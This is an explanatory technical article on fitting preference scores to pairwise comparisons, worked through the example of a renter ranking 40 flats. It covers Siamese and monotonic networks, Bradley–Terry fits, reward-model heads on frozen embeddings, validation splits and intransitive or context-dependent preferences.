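B's score went up slightly even though B lost, which couldn't happen in a score table. A third flat with area 0.5 and commute 2 goes from −0.70 to 0.35, although the renter never compared it with anything. These are large changes for one answer, so real runs use smaller steps and average the gradient over a batch of comparisons.

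Sharing the weights also guarantees that the order of the two flats doesn't matter. If f is the network, the margin it predicts for A over B is f(A) − f(B). Swapping the flats only reverses the sign of the margin, so after the logistic function a probability of 64 per cent becomes 36 per cent. A network that took both feature vectors at once, as 16 inputs, could give the first flat a 60 per cent chance in both orders, and it wouldn't produce a score for a single flat. The only part of the model in which order deliberately matters is the constant that corrects for a renter who favours the first listing.

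Programmers call the shared-weight design a *Siamese network*. *Deep Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* used one to compute a utility for each item and a preference probability for each pair. The network was meant to replace Gaussian processes, statistical models that also estimate how uncertain each score is, but whose computing time grows with the cube of the amount of data. On two benchmark datasets, the networks predicted preferences about as well as existing methods and were much faster.

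The whole training program is short:

```
X     = feature vectors of all candidates, scaled
train = list of (winner, loser) pairs
val   = pairs kept out of training
net   = 8 inputs -> 16 ReLU units -> 1 score

repeat:
    for each small batch of pairs (w, l) in train:
        diff = net(X[w]) - net(X[l])        # same weights both times
        loss = average of log(1 + exp(-diff))
        g    = gradient of loss with respect to the weights
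        weights = weights - step * (g + decay * weights)
    if the loss on val is the lowest so far: save the weights
    if it has not improved for 20 passes: stop

load the saved weights
scores = net(X)                             # one score per candidate
```

### What the network knows about a candidate

The least informative input is the flat's position in the list, encoded as a *one-hot* vector. The vector for the seventh flat has 40 entries, all 0 except the seventh, which is 1. Multiplying it by a set of weights picks out the seventh weight, so a network with one-hot inputs and no hidden layer is a table with one score per flat. Hidden units add weights without adding information, and a forty-first flat would have no entry in the table.

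Score tables work well when there are many answers. In the chatbot ranking that Sun and colleagues describe in their paper on the Bradley–Terry model, 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model, compared with 15 for each of the renter's flats.

Hand-made features, such as the renter's eight facts, allow an answer about one flat to inform the scores of others. In 1973 Springall made the score a weighted sum of the features, which reduces the problem to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. The renter should fit this model first, because it has only eight weights. A network is worth using only if it predicts held-out comparisons better. Hand-made features contain only what somebody thought to record, so if the renter cares about daylight and no feature is related to it, neither model can learn that preference.

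An embedding of the listing's text or photographs might capture daylight. The usual approach is to *freeze* the pretrained model that produces the embedding and train only the small network on top, called the *head*. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) justifies this for language models on the grounds that the pretrained part has already learned general representations from huge amounts of text, while the head learns only from the preference data. It also cites findings that retraining just the last layer on a smaller dataset can make a network much more robust.

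The head can be very simple. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) got strong results from a weighted sum of frozen image-and-text features, although its training pairs came from altered captions rather than people's choices. A larger head can still perform poorly. *OR Else* (2026) put a hidden layer of 512 units on a frozen language model and trained about a million weights on 8,000 pairs. The scores ordered only 60 to 61 per cent of those training pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

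Embeddings are long, and the number of weights grows with them. Take an embedding of 2,048 numbers and two hidden layers of 256 units each. Every unit has one weight per input and one constant:

- first hidden layer: 2,048 × 256 + 256 = 524,544
- second hidden layer: 256 × 256 + 256 = 65,792
- output: 256 + 1 = 257

The network has 590,593 parameters, 89 per cent of them in the first layer. The next table compares this network with the other options for the renter's 40 flats and 300 answers.

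| Input | Network | Weights and constants | Per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | none (score table) | 40 | 0.1 |
| One-hot | 16 hidden units | 673 | 2.2 |
| 8 features | weighted sum | 8 | 0.03 |
| 8 features | 16 hidden units | 161 | 0.5 |
| Embedding of 2,048 | weighted sum | 2,048 | 6.8 |
| Embedding of 2,048 | two layers of 256 | 590,593 | 1,969 |

Unless some of the embeddings are linear combinations of others, a weighted sum of an embedding, with its 2,048 weights, can give the 40 flats any set of scores, just as a score table can. The features then restrict the scores only through regularisation, which favours small weights and so tends to give similar scores to flats with similar embeddings.

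### Small networks against fine-tuned language models

Instead of freezing a pretrained model, one can *fine-tune* it, which means training its own weights on the comparisons too. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on language models' responses to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their small network took embeddings of 2,048 numbers as input and had 256 hidden units per layer, with fewer than 600,000 weights in total. They compared it with fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and Gemma 2B, a newer and stronger one.

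The researchers trained each predictor on between 500 and 10,000 comparisons, with about 45, 40, 30 or 5 per cent of the answers wrong. At 45 per cent, the answers are barely better than coin flips. All the answers came from other reward models, which are networks already trained to score responses, rather than from people, and the researchers added the errors artificially.

The small network beat GPT-2 in every condition. It matched or beat Gemma 2B when the answers were few or unreliable, and did about as well on the harmlessness prompts throughout. It fell behind on the helpfulness prompts because Gemma 2B gained more from extra and more accurate answers. The small network's results also varied less between training runs.

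With the embeddings already computed, the small network took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor to train on 10,000 comparisons and score 4,000 test examples. GPT-2 needed more than two hours on the same kind of hardware, and Gemma 2B needed 79 minutes on a graphics card. Sun and colleagues concede that cheaper computing may eventually remove the small network's speed advantage. That advantage matters little in the renter's case, because answers are scarcer than computing time.

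The results with few comparisons are therefore the relevant ones, and they favour the small network. But the smallest training set had 500 answers, more than the renter will give. The judges may also have made the task easier than a person would, since an embedding from one language model is likely to contain much of what another language model uses to score a response. It may contain less of what makes someone like a flat. GPT-2 is also a weak baseline now. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) describes small language models that are competitive on reward-modelling benchmarks after fine-tuning with some of their layers frozen, a compromise between the two approaches.

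### How large the network should be

To study network size, Luo and colleagues simulated choices between two options, where each option's utility was a wavy, nonlinear function of ten features. They trained networks 4 to 4,096 units wide and 3 to 13 layers deep, giving the networks between 64 and about 20 million weights. Each network learned from 16,384 comparisons and was evaluated during training on another 8,192. The researchers repeated every configuration 50 times.

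*Regret* is the utility lost by taking the option with the higher score instead of the better one. As the networks grew, regret first fell, then stayed nearly flat over a broad range of sizes, and finally rose. The pattern was the same for both models of choice and for two other utility functions.

Two kinds of error explain this shape. *Approximation error* is the error that would remain if we could pick the best possible weights for a network of a given size. A network with four units can't follow a wavy function closely, whatever its weights. *Estimation error* comes from having to choose the weights using a limited number of noisy answers. Let L be a network's expected loss on new comparisons and L̂ its average loss on the training comparisons. For the network with the lowest training loss, Luo and colleagues show that

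L(trained network) − L(true utilities) ≤ [lowest L for this size − L(true utilities)] + 2 · [largest gap between L and L̂ for this size].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which shrinks as the network grows. The second bracket bounds the estimation error and grows with the network, because a larger family of networks is more likely to include one that fits the training answers by luck. In the flat region, making the network larger has little effect on the sum of the two brackets.

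The number of weights grows in proportion to a network's depth but with the square of its width, so Luo and colleagues recommend deep networks over wide ones to save weights. The flat region is more useful to the renter, because it means the exact size isn't critical. The error probably begins to rise at a much smaller size for the renter, though, with 300 comparisons rather than 16,384. One hidden layer with 4, 16 or 64 units is a reasonable range to try.

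### Scaling, validation and stopping

Features need similar scales before training starts. As the toy example showed, a training step changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies. That change is multiplied by the feature again when it reaches the hidden unit, so its effect grows with the square of the feature. If a flat's rent is 1,200 and its balcony is recorded as 1, a step moves the hidden unit 1.44 million times as far through the rent as through the balcony. The usual fix is to subtract each feature's average over the list and divide by its standard deviation. The program must keep both numbers and apply them to any flat added later. For embeddings, the theory of Sun and colleagues assumes values between 0 and 1, which rescaling can always achieve.

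*Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Like the other penalties, it keeps scores finite, and it also makes the network less able to fit chance patterns in the answers. It works properly only on scaled features. For example, recording floor area in square feet instead of square metres makes the numbers about eleven times larger, so the weight can be eleven times smaller and is barely penalised.

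An *L1 penalty*, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, sets many of them to exactly zero. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) found that it could raise a reward model's accuracy by at least 3 per cent when the pretrained model stayed frozen. The penalty suits long embeddings because most of the 2,048 numbers probably have nothing to do with the renter's taste. *OR Else* used weight decay with *dropout*, which switches off a random tenth of the hidden units at each training step so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

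We can't use the training loss to choose the penalty strength, the number of units or when to stop training, because it nearly always improves with a larger network and a longer run. The program therefore needs *validation* comparisons that it doesn't train on. There are two ways to set them aside.

Splitting by pair means holding out, say, 60 of the 300 comparisons at random. The flats in those pairs still appear in the training pairs, so the test measures how well the network predicts missing comparisons between flats already on the list. If the renter answered the same question twice, both answers must go in the same set, or the training data will include part of the test.

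Splitting by candidate holds out some flats entirely, which measures how well the network scores a flat it has never seen, but it removes many more answers from training. Holding out 8 of the 40 flats leaves about 191 comparisons for training. About 98 others pair a held-out flat with a training flat, and only about 11 compare two held-out flats.

The right split depends on what the scores are for. A renter choosing from the 40 flats should split by pair, while one who wants to score next week's listings should split by candidate. *Reusing Embeddings* tested on new prompts, so every candidate in its test was new.

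With 60 of the 300 answers held out for validation and a pair accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is about five percentage points, which is more than the likely difference between 16 hidden units and 64. In *cross-validation*, the renter splits the answers into five parts, trains the network five times with a different part held out each time, and averages the results. This uses all 300 answers for validation and cuts the standard error to a little over two points. The renter can then train once more on all the answers with the best settings. The extra runs take very little time at these sizes. On a 128-core server, Sun and colleagues trained and tested 6,000 networks in 17.3 hours.

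### Networks that can only go up

All else equal, the renter surely prefers a lower rent. Nothing in an ordinary network enforces this, and if the more expensive flats in the first hundred comparisons happened to be the nicer ones, it may learn to give higher scores to higher rents. A *monotonic network* prevents this error. If all its weights are positive and the fixed function in its units never decreases, raising an input can never lower the score.

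Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, keep the weights positive by storing an unconstrained number for each one and using its exponential as the weight. Features that the renter wants less of, such as rent, commute and noise, need to be negated before they enter the network. But the renter might like the third floor best, so the first-layer weights on the floor number should be free to take either sign.

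The choice of the fixed function matters more here than usual. A network with positive weights and ReLU units can only curve upwards, so each further improvement in a feature counts for at least as much as the last. It can't represent the preferences of a renter who hates a fifty-minute commute but is indifferent between ten minutes and twenty. The toy network managed that only with a negative output weight. This limit may be why Wang and colleagues found that a close relative of the ReLU struggled with complicated utility functions. They chose Swish, a smooth function that dips slightly for negative inputs, so their networks aren't strictly monotonic. The S-shaped logistic function avoids both problems and performed nearly as well as Swish in their tests.

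They trained eight such networks, put their scores on a common scale and averaged them. With 10 or 20 initial comparisons, pair accuracy on six test problems was 86 to 96 per cent, compared with 82 to 92 per cent for a Gaussian process. Removing the monotonicity constraint made the search for the best option less successful, but still more successful than with the Gaussian process.

The networks were large for the amount of data. On the problem with eight features, each had 1,921 weights and constants and learned from 20 comparisons. Networks with two, three and four layers also behaved similarly. The number of weights is therefore only a rough guide to the risk of overfitting, since constraints and averaging reduce that risk. However, the decision makers in these tests were simulated, and their utilities all increased with every feature, so the monotonicity constraint was always correct.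 A monotonic network could not represent the preferences of a real renter who dislikes very large flats because of the cleaning.

### A free score for each candidate

Features never describe a flat completely. The renter might love one flat for its view, which no feature records, and a network that sees only the eight facts has to give the same score to any other flat with the same facts. Combining the score table with the network solves this. The score of flat i becomes

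s_i = u_i + f(x_i),

where u_i is a free number for that flat and f(x_i) is the network's output for its feature vector.

Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, tested this model on 21,385 professional tennis matches between 389 players, with 66 features per match. They trained on matches up to June 2023, tuned on the following year and tested on the year after. The combined model predicted 64.6 per cent of the winners, compared with 63.8 per cent for the network alone, 63.4 for free scores plus a weighted sum of the features, and 60.7 for free scores alone. Most of the improvement over free scores alone came from the features, and adding free scores to the network raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

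A tennis player's age, recent form and playing surface change from match to match, which lets the program separate the player's lasting ability from the effect of circumstances. The proof that the two parts are identifiable relies on this variation. A flat's features are the same in every comparison, so u_i could account for the whole score without the network. The renter's version therefore needs a penalty on the free numbers, so that the program uses them only where the features fail to explain the answers. The penalty also keeps the number for an unbeaten flat finite. A new flat starts with u_i = 0, so its score depends only on its features.

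### Boosted trees

For tables of hand-made features, the main alternative to a small network is a *boosted tree* model, which computes a score by adding up numbers from many small decision trees. Each tree chooses its number using a few tests, such as whether the rent is above 1,100, and each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Trees don't need scaled features, and in *Reusing Embeddings* the boosted-tree program LightGBM finished in 8 seconds, while the network took 28.

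In their comparison of losses, Sun and colleagues trained LightGBM with the classification loss, on one candidate at a time, because they considered neural networks the only practical choice for the Siamese design. The trees generally beat networks trained with the pairwise loss, as did networks trained with the classification loss. However, boosted trees can also be trained with pairwise losses, and ranking software has long done this, because it needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to each score.

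A tree model's score changes in jumps, so two flats with the same answers to every question in every tree get the same score, and the model can't rank them even if they are the top two. A renter who tries both methods can compare them by pair accuracy on held-out comparisons. Their losses aren't comparable if the trees use the classification loss, because the difference between two tree scores then doesn't give a preference probability.

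## What the scores mean when answers are clean, noisy or circular

Training gives every flat a score, even when the renter's answers contradict each other. The renter may be fully consistent, may make mistakes, or may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a doctoral student in computational neuroscience, simulated all three cases in *Inferring utility functions from locally non-transitive preferences* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong and the blog *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*.

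Kirchner trained a multilayer perceptron with the pairwise loss on simulated comparisons between the items of an ordered list. With clean answers, the loss was close to zero after 20,000 steps, and the scores rose by about the same amount from each item to the next. With 10 per cent of the choices made at random, the network still recovered the order. When Kirchner added a loop to the preferences, the scores near the loop were closer together, but the network still gave a reasonable approximation of the utility function. In the comments, Kirchner (posting as Jan) concedes that a network was "total overkill" for sorting a list, but says he used one because neural networks are usually used for preference learning.

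Kirchner found the squeezed scores the most exciting result because they suggest that errors could replace lotteries as a way to measure distance. That works only if errors become rarer as the margin grows, which happens in neither the clean answers nor the random ones.

### Even spacing from clean answers

When the answers are clean, the pairwise loss has no minimum and doesn't determine how the scores are spaced, so Kirchner's even spacing must come from the training procedure.

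If a score table for six flats starts with every score at zero, all the predicted probabilities are one half. Each win then raises a flat's score by 0.5 times the step size, and each loss lowers it by the same amount. With every pair compared once, the best flat has five wins, so its score rises by 2.5 times the step size. The next has four wins and a loss, so its score rises by 1.5 times the step size. The other scores change by 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5 times the step size, so a single step spaces the flats evenly.

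After that, the narrowest gaps grow fastest and catch up with the wider ones. After 20,000 steps of size 0.1, the five gaps are about 6.7, 6.2, 6.1, 6.2 and 6.7, which is roughly the pattern Kirchner saw.

Repeating a question changes the spacing between scores, even if the renter always gives the same answer. Suppose the renter prefers A to B and B to C, and the training data contain the first answer ten times and the second once. After long training, the gap between A and B exceeds the gap between B and C by about log(10) = 2.30. This difference comes only from how often the program asked each question, so it doesn't measure how much the renter likes A.

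### Errors at a constant rate

In Kirchner's noisy case, about 5 per cent of the answers are wrong, whether the two items are neighbours on the list or the first and last. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent a constant error rate.

Suppose flat A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 95 per cent of the time. Fitted alone, each pair would have a score margin of log(19) = 2.94. But adding the margins for A over B and B over C puts A 5.89 above C, which predicts that A beats C 99.7 per cent of the time. The best fit is therefore a compromise between the three margins. The gradient of the loss with respect to a flat's score is the difference between its predicted and observed wins, so the two are equal for every flat when the loss is lowest.

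B wins 0.05 + 0.95 = 1 of its two comparisons on average, which puts it halfway between A and C. A wins 1.90 of its two. If d is the gap between neighbours, then

1/(1 + exp(−d)) + 1/(1 + exp(−2d)) = 1.90,

which gives d = 2.31. The model predicts that A beats B 91 per cent of the time, B beats C 91 per cent of the time and A beats C 99 per cent of the time. The order is right, although all three probabilities are wrong.

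The gaps also depend on how long the list is. With six flats and the same 95 per cent for every pair, neighbouring scores are only 1.2 to 1.6 apart, because more of the comparisons are between flats far apart in the ranking, where the model predicts fewer mistakes. Adding three flats therefore moves the scores of A and B closer together, though the renter chooses between them exactly as before. Allowing for 10 per cent random answers in the loss doesn't help, because the gaps then become infinite, as with clean answers.

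### A loop above a fourth flat

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with the same probability p, and that all three beat a fourth flat, D, nine times in ten. Within the loop, each flat wins p + (1 − p) = 1 of its two comparisons on average, whatever p is. Equal scores predict the same total, ½ + ½ = 1, so the three flats tie at log(9) = 2.20 above D. Each pair in the loop then has an average loss of log(2) = 0.693, the same as guessing.

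A, B and C get equal scores both when p is 0.5 and when p is 1. When p is 0.5, the renter is indifferent between them, so the tie is correct. When p is 1, the renter has a firm preference in every pair, but the model still gives each option a 50% chance.

A loop in the answers isn't enough to tell these renters apart. If a renter likes three flats equally, their answers form a loop one time in four. A careful renter whose answers each have a 95 per cent chance of being right still produces a loop about one time in 20. Three hundred different pairs drawn at random from the 780 contain about 560 complete triples of flats, so the careful renter would produce roughly 27 loops by accident. Repeating the three questions is more informative, because a renter who answers at random reproduces the same loop only one time in eight, while one with a firm circular preference reproduces it every time.

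### The closest Bradley–Terry model

A general result explains all these fits. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the real ones. If the renter picks A over B with probability ω and the model predicts q, the divergence is

ω·log(ω/q) + (1 − ω)·log((1 − ω)/(1 − q)).

This is the model's average loss minus the lowest average loss any prediction could achieve. It is zero when q equals ω and positive otherwise. In the example with constant errors, it is 0.012 for neighbouring flats and 0.042 for A and C. For a pair in the loop, it is zero if the renter picks each flat half the time and the full 0.693 if the renter always picks the same one.

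Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the expected pairwise loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence between the real preference probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it comes up. With enough answers, training therefore converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the renter's real preference probabilities, and matches them exactly if a Bradley–Terry model can.

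Because of the weighting, the choice of questions can change which option scores highest. Suppose the renter picks A over B 55 per cent of the time, B over C 55 per cent of the time and C over A 95 per cent of the time. If the program asks about all three pairs equally often, C scores 0.58 above B and B scores 0.58 above A. If it asks about C and A less than one-ninth as often as each of the other two pairs, the order reverses and A scores highest.

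A Bradley–Terry model fits exactly whenever winners and losers are independent, meaning that knowing which flat won a comparison does not help predict which flat it beat. A flat's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share of all wins to its share of all losses. The model can also fit when the renter's winners and losers are not independent, but some other set of comparisons, in which they are independent, then has the same preference probabilities.

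A related condition that is easier to check is that, under a Bradley–Terry model, the odds around any loop must multiply to 1. In the constant-error example they multiply to 19 × 19 × 1/19 = 19, and in a loop with p = 0.8 they multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may fit badly when someone makes the preferred option by editing the rejected one. This problem would arise if a program showed the renter each listing next to a copy with a lower rent, since the loser could then be inferred from the winner.

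Pukdee and colleagues tested convergence on artificial data with 16 items, each described by 128 numbers. Each item in turn served as the context for scoring all 16, and the scores lay between −1 and 1. One set of preferences followed a Bradley–Terry model. The researchers made the other by adding up to 20 loops of three items in each context. Like the loop of flats, these leave every item's expected wins unchanged, so the target scores stay the same. The table shows the root-mean-square error for scores and the mean absolute error, in percentage points, for preference probabilities, both averaged over five runs.

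| Comparisons | Score error, no loops | Score error, loops | Probability error, no loops | Probability error, loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

More data improved the scores about equally in both cases, but the loops added three to four percentage points to the probability error at every dataset size. The renter's 300 answers correspond to the rows near the top of the table, where the loops hardly affected the scores because the shortage of data mattered far more. The renter's errors may be smaller than those in the table, since the network had to learn 256 scores and the renter has only 40 flats.

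### Averaging a loop away or breaking it

*Hodge decomposition* explicitly separates the loops from the scores. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2010) uses it to rank incomplete and unbalanced data. The method treats each preference as a flow along an edge of the *comparison graph*, whose nodes are the candidates and whose edges are the compared pairs. Together, these flows split in exactly one way into differences between scores and a circular flow, in which as much enters each node as leaves it. If the graph is connected, the scores are unique up to a constant, and solving one set of linear equations gives them without training.

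In the loop with preferences of 55, 55 and 95 per cent, we can use the log odds as flows: 0.20 from A to B, 0.20 from B to C and 2.94 from C to A. Their average, 1.12, is the circular flow. Subtracting it from each edge leaves C 0.91 above B and B 0.91 above A, the same order as the Bradley–Terry fit with equal questioning. The circular part, which the scores leave out, accounts for 43 per cent of the sum of squared flows. In a Bradley–Terry model this part is always zero. Luo and colleagues call this the "curl-free condition" and give it as the reason the model is transitive.

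Hodge decomposition needs a strength for every edge, which is a problem when a renter answers each question only once. The log odds estimated from a single answer are infinite, so we would have to use flows of +1 and −1 instead. The basic version also gives an edge with two answers the same weight as one with 200, whereas the pairwise loss automatically gives more weight to edges with more answers.

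Another way to repair a loop is to choose the order that contradicts the fewest preferences. In the same example, the orders A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B each contradict one preference, while the Hodge order, C–B–A, contradicts two. This count ignores the strength of each preference, so A–B–C ties with B–C–A and C–A–B even though it overrides a 95 per cent preference to keep two that are close to coin flips. Weighting the contradictions by strength rules out A–B–C but leaves the other two tied.

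*Turning some inconsistent preferences into consistent ones* describes a related repair that changes as few preferences as possible, but it often has no unique result either. Finding the order with the fewest contradictions is also NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of candidates. Forty flats have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders, though good software can often solve lists of this length. For choosing a flat, averaging seems better because it uses the strength of the preferences and doesn't break ties arbitrarily.

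### Why one utility function may not be enough

Real choices, like the hypothetical loops above, may not fit a single utility function. Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the difference between two utilities with a more general function of both items, which can represent loops. Their experiments supported the conjecture that violations of a single ranking are "ubiquitous" in real preference data. With this function, items no longer have a single score, so a renter couldn't simply take the flat with the highest one.

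One possible cause of circular answers is that preferences depend on circumstances. Luo and colleagues give the example of three tennis players with lasting abilities of 1, 0 and −1, whose age adds 3 points at 25 and nothing at 20 or 30. The best player beats the second when both are 25. The second, at 25, beats the third at 20. The third, at 25, is the favourite against the best player at 30, by 2 points to 1. If each player's age is held fixed, there is no loop. A renter who answers some questions before changing jobs and others afterwards could create a loop in the same way, and recording the date of each answer would help to explain it.

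People's choices can also depend on which other options are available. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which 70 per cent of people choose a trip to Paris over one to London, both with free coffee. When the same London trip without coffee is added as a third option, the share choosing London with coffee rises from 30 to 40 per cent. A model that gives each trip a fixed utility and independent noise can't explain this, because in such a model adding an option never makes another more popular.

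De Peuter and colleagues explain such *context effects* with a stable utility function. In their model, people estimate the utility of each option and compare the options attribute by attribute, both with some error. They then choose the option with the highest expected utility given those estimates and comparisons. London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, which is some evidence that London with coffee is a good trip. *Rational inference of relative preferences* argues instead that such behaviour refutes the assumption of a fixed utility for each option, and treats desirability as relative to the options available.

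De Peuter and colleagues tested their model on four sets of human choices. They compared it with a Bradley–Terry model and with the linear context logit, which shifts the weight of each feature according to the average features of the options shown. They also combined the two context models. The table shows the total loss for each, so lower numbers are better.

| Choices | Bradley–Terry | Linear context logit | De Peuter and colleagues | Combined |
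|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, one of three | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Most compact voting district, one of two | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars, one of six | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Best-value rental, one of three | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The best context model lowered the loss by 2 to 6 per cent. The hotel and rental studies used options chosen to produce context effects, so the gains for an ordinary list could be smaller. Only the voting districts were presented in pairs, like the renter's flats.

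Even the gain on voting districts may have little to do with context. The Bradley–Terry model in these tests used a weighted sum of the features. With two options x and y, the linear context logit adds (x + y)ᵀA(x − y)/2 to the margin, where A is a learned matrix. If A is symmetric, this term equals xᵀAx/2 − yᵀAy/2, which is the difference between the values of a single quadratic utility function at x and y. A score network could learn that function without any context effect. Only the antisymmetric part of A can produce loops, and the published losses don't separate its contribution from that of the symmetric part.

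### Several values in one person

A loop can also arise when a person has several values and no fixed way to weigh them. Suppose the renter ranks three flats from best to worst as A, B, C on rent, B, C, A on quiet, and C, A, B on size, and picks whichever flat is better on more of these criteria. A beats B on rent and size, B beats C on rent and quiet, and C beats A on quiet and size. The renter ranks the flats consistently on each criterion and applies the same rule every time, but no utility function fits all three answers.

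Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study this problem for people choosing a rule for an automated system. They use *internal pluralism* to mean that one person judges the rule by several priorities, each with its own authority. Their example is a choice between saving 1,000 people and saving one's own mother from a runaway trolley. The person may have strong reasons on both sides and no decisive answer. Forcing a comparison hides this conflict and, at worst, produces an arbitrary choice.

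The Bradley–Terry model reduces all this evidence to one difference in score and treats indecision as noise. Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict, where priorities strongly favour opposite sides, from indifference, where no priority favours either side. The tie models described earlier treat both as a small difference in score. That is right for two flats the renter finds interchangeable, but more doubtful when one flat is quiet but far from work and the other is noisy but next door to work, since a small change in the renter's job could make either one clearly better.

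In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that forcing people to choose reduced accuracy a great deal on some measures and modestly on others when they resolved their indecision in ways that didn't match the program's model. Letting people report indecision sped up learning considerably, even if they didn't say whether it came from conflict or indifference. A "can't decide" button would therefore be easy to add to the renter's program. But the simulations gave each feature its own priority, and real people may use the button less consistently.

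Flanigan and Si also show that some priorities can't be expressed in single comparisons. For example, someone who doesn't want a rule to harm one group disproportionately can't judge one case without knowing what the rule does in the others. The same problem would arise for someone choosing five flats for a company that wanted them spread across the city, but not for a renter who wants one home.

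### Whether smoothing misstates what a person wants

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the main methods of training AI systems from human feedback assume that a reward or utility function models people's preferences well. Fitting a utility function to circular answers removes errors if the circularity is a mistake, but misstates the person's preferences if it reflects what they want. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann, 2022) argues that rationality requires transitive preferences only in some cases, because the utility of a difference between two options need not be linear.

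For example, a renter might ignore rent differences below €50 a month. Three flats cost €1,000, €1,040 and €1,080, and each is quieter than the one before. The renter prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because they ignore the €40 difference and choose the quieter flat. But they prefer the first to the third, because the extra quiet isn't worth €80 to them. If the three preferences are equally strong, all three flats get the same score, and the scores don't show the €50 rule.

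A reader raised a similar objection, asking Kirchner whether a utility function is the right way to approximate inconsistent preferences. Kirchner agreed that this wasn't obvious and mentioned a possible answer, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. He admitted that it is "not very computable". He also suggested comparing the fitted utilities with a baseline that predicts every choice with a coin flip.

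That test can miss a loop if it averages the loss over all pairs. For A, B, C and D, the average loss is 0.51, below the coin-flip loss of 0.693, but all of the improvement comes from the three pairs that include D. The model does no better than a coin flip on the pairs among A, B and C, which determine which flat to take, so the test should measure the loss on the leading candidates separately.

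De Peuter and colleagues explain context effects by supposing that people have stable utilities but perceive them imperfectly. If so, people can have utilities and still choose inconsistently, and a better model of their errors should recover those utilities. This may be right for decoys, but it doesn't apply to the renter who ignores differences below €50, because that rule is part of what the renter wants.

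*The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) proposes a rule that keeps only the preferences that hold up when both options are compared with every other option. It ranks X at least as high as Y if every option that matches or beats X also matches or beats Y, and X matches or beats every option that Y does. Nishimura shows that this is the only rule with certain sensible properties for inferring true preferences from choices that contain mistakes. Applied to the majority preferences among A, B, C and D, the rule ranks A, B and C above D but leaves those three unranked against each other. Bradley–Terry would instead score the three as equally good. A renter who sees "unranked" can rule out D and might be able to choose among the other three after another visit.

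## When scores carry over to pairs and candidates never compared

The renter's 300 answers cover at most 300 of the 780 pairs, so the scores have to predict the other 480 or more. Next week's listings will add flats that appear in none of the answers. If the renter then starts looking at houses outside the city, the program will have to score homes unlike any it has learned from. Each situation needs its own test:

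- A *new-pair test* uses pairs the person has not compared, made up of candidates that appear in other comparisons.
- A *new-candidate test* uses candidates that appear in no training comparison but come from the same source as the training candidates.
- A *shifted test* uses candidates of a different kind or from a different source.

Splitting the answers by pair tests the network on new pairs, and splitting them by candidate tests it on new candidates. For a shifted test, the renter can hold out a whole group, such as the ten flats in one district. That leaves about 167 of the 300 comparisons for training. About 17 of the others compare two held-out flats, which tests whether the network can order the flats within the new district. The remaining comparisons, about 115, pair a held-out flat with a training flat, which tests whether the network rates the district as a whole too high or too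 low. With only 17 answers, the standard error of the pair accuracy is about ten percentage points, so the test within the district can reveal only a bad failure.

### Score tables, Elo ratings and new flats

A list of 40 flats can be ranked without a network, using a score table that has only 40 numbers to learn and can represent any order. The Elo system for rating chess players is even simpler. After each game, the winner takes K·(1 − p) points from the loser, where K is a constant and p is the winner's chance of winning, calculated from the ratings before the game. This is one gradient step on the pairwise loss of a score table, with scores measured in points and every 400 points multiplying the odds by ten. The common choice of K = 32 corresponds to a step size of 0.18.

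If the renter only wants to rank flats that each appear in many comparisons, the objection is right. But a new flat has no comparisons, so a score table leaves it at its starting number, and a damp basement would get the same score as a bright flat next to the renter's office. Elo likewise gives every new player the same rating, often 1,500.

Features let the new flat borrow from similar ones. For a weighted sum of features, we can say exactly how much. When the renter picks A over B, one training step changes the score of any other flat C by

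step size × push × x_C · (x_A − x_B),

where x_A, x_B and x_C are the feature vectors and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. C's score rises if C resembles A more than B in the ways that A and B differ. Suppose A is quiet and small, with quiet 1 and area −1, and B is noisy and large, with quiet −1 and area 1. The difference is (2, −2). If C is quiet and of average size, (1, 0), the product is 2. With a push of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, C's score goes up by 0.1, although the renter has never seen C. A large flat with average noise, (0, 1), goes down by 0.1.

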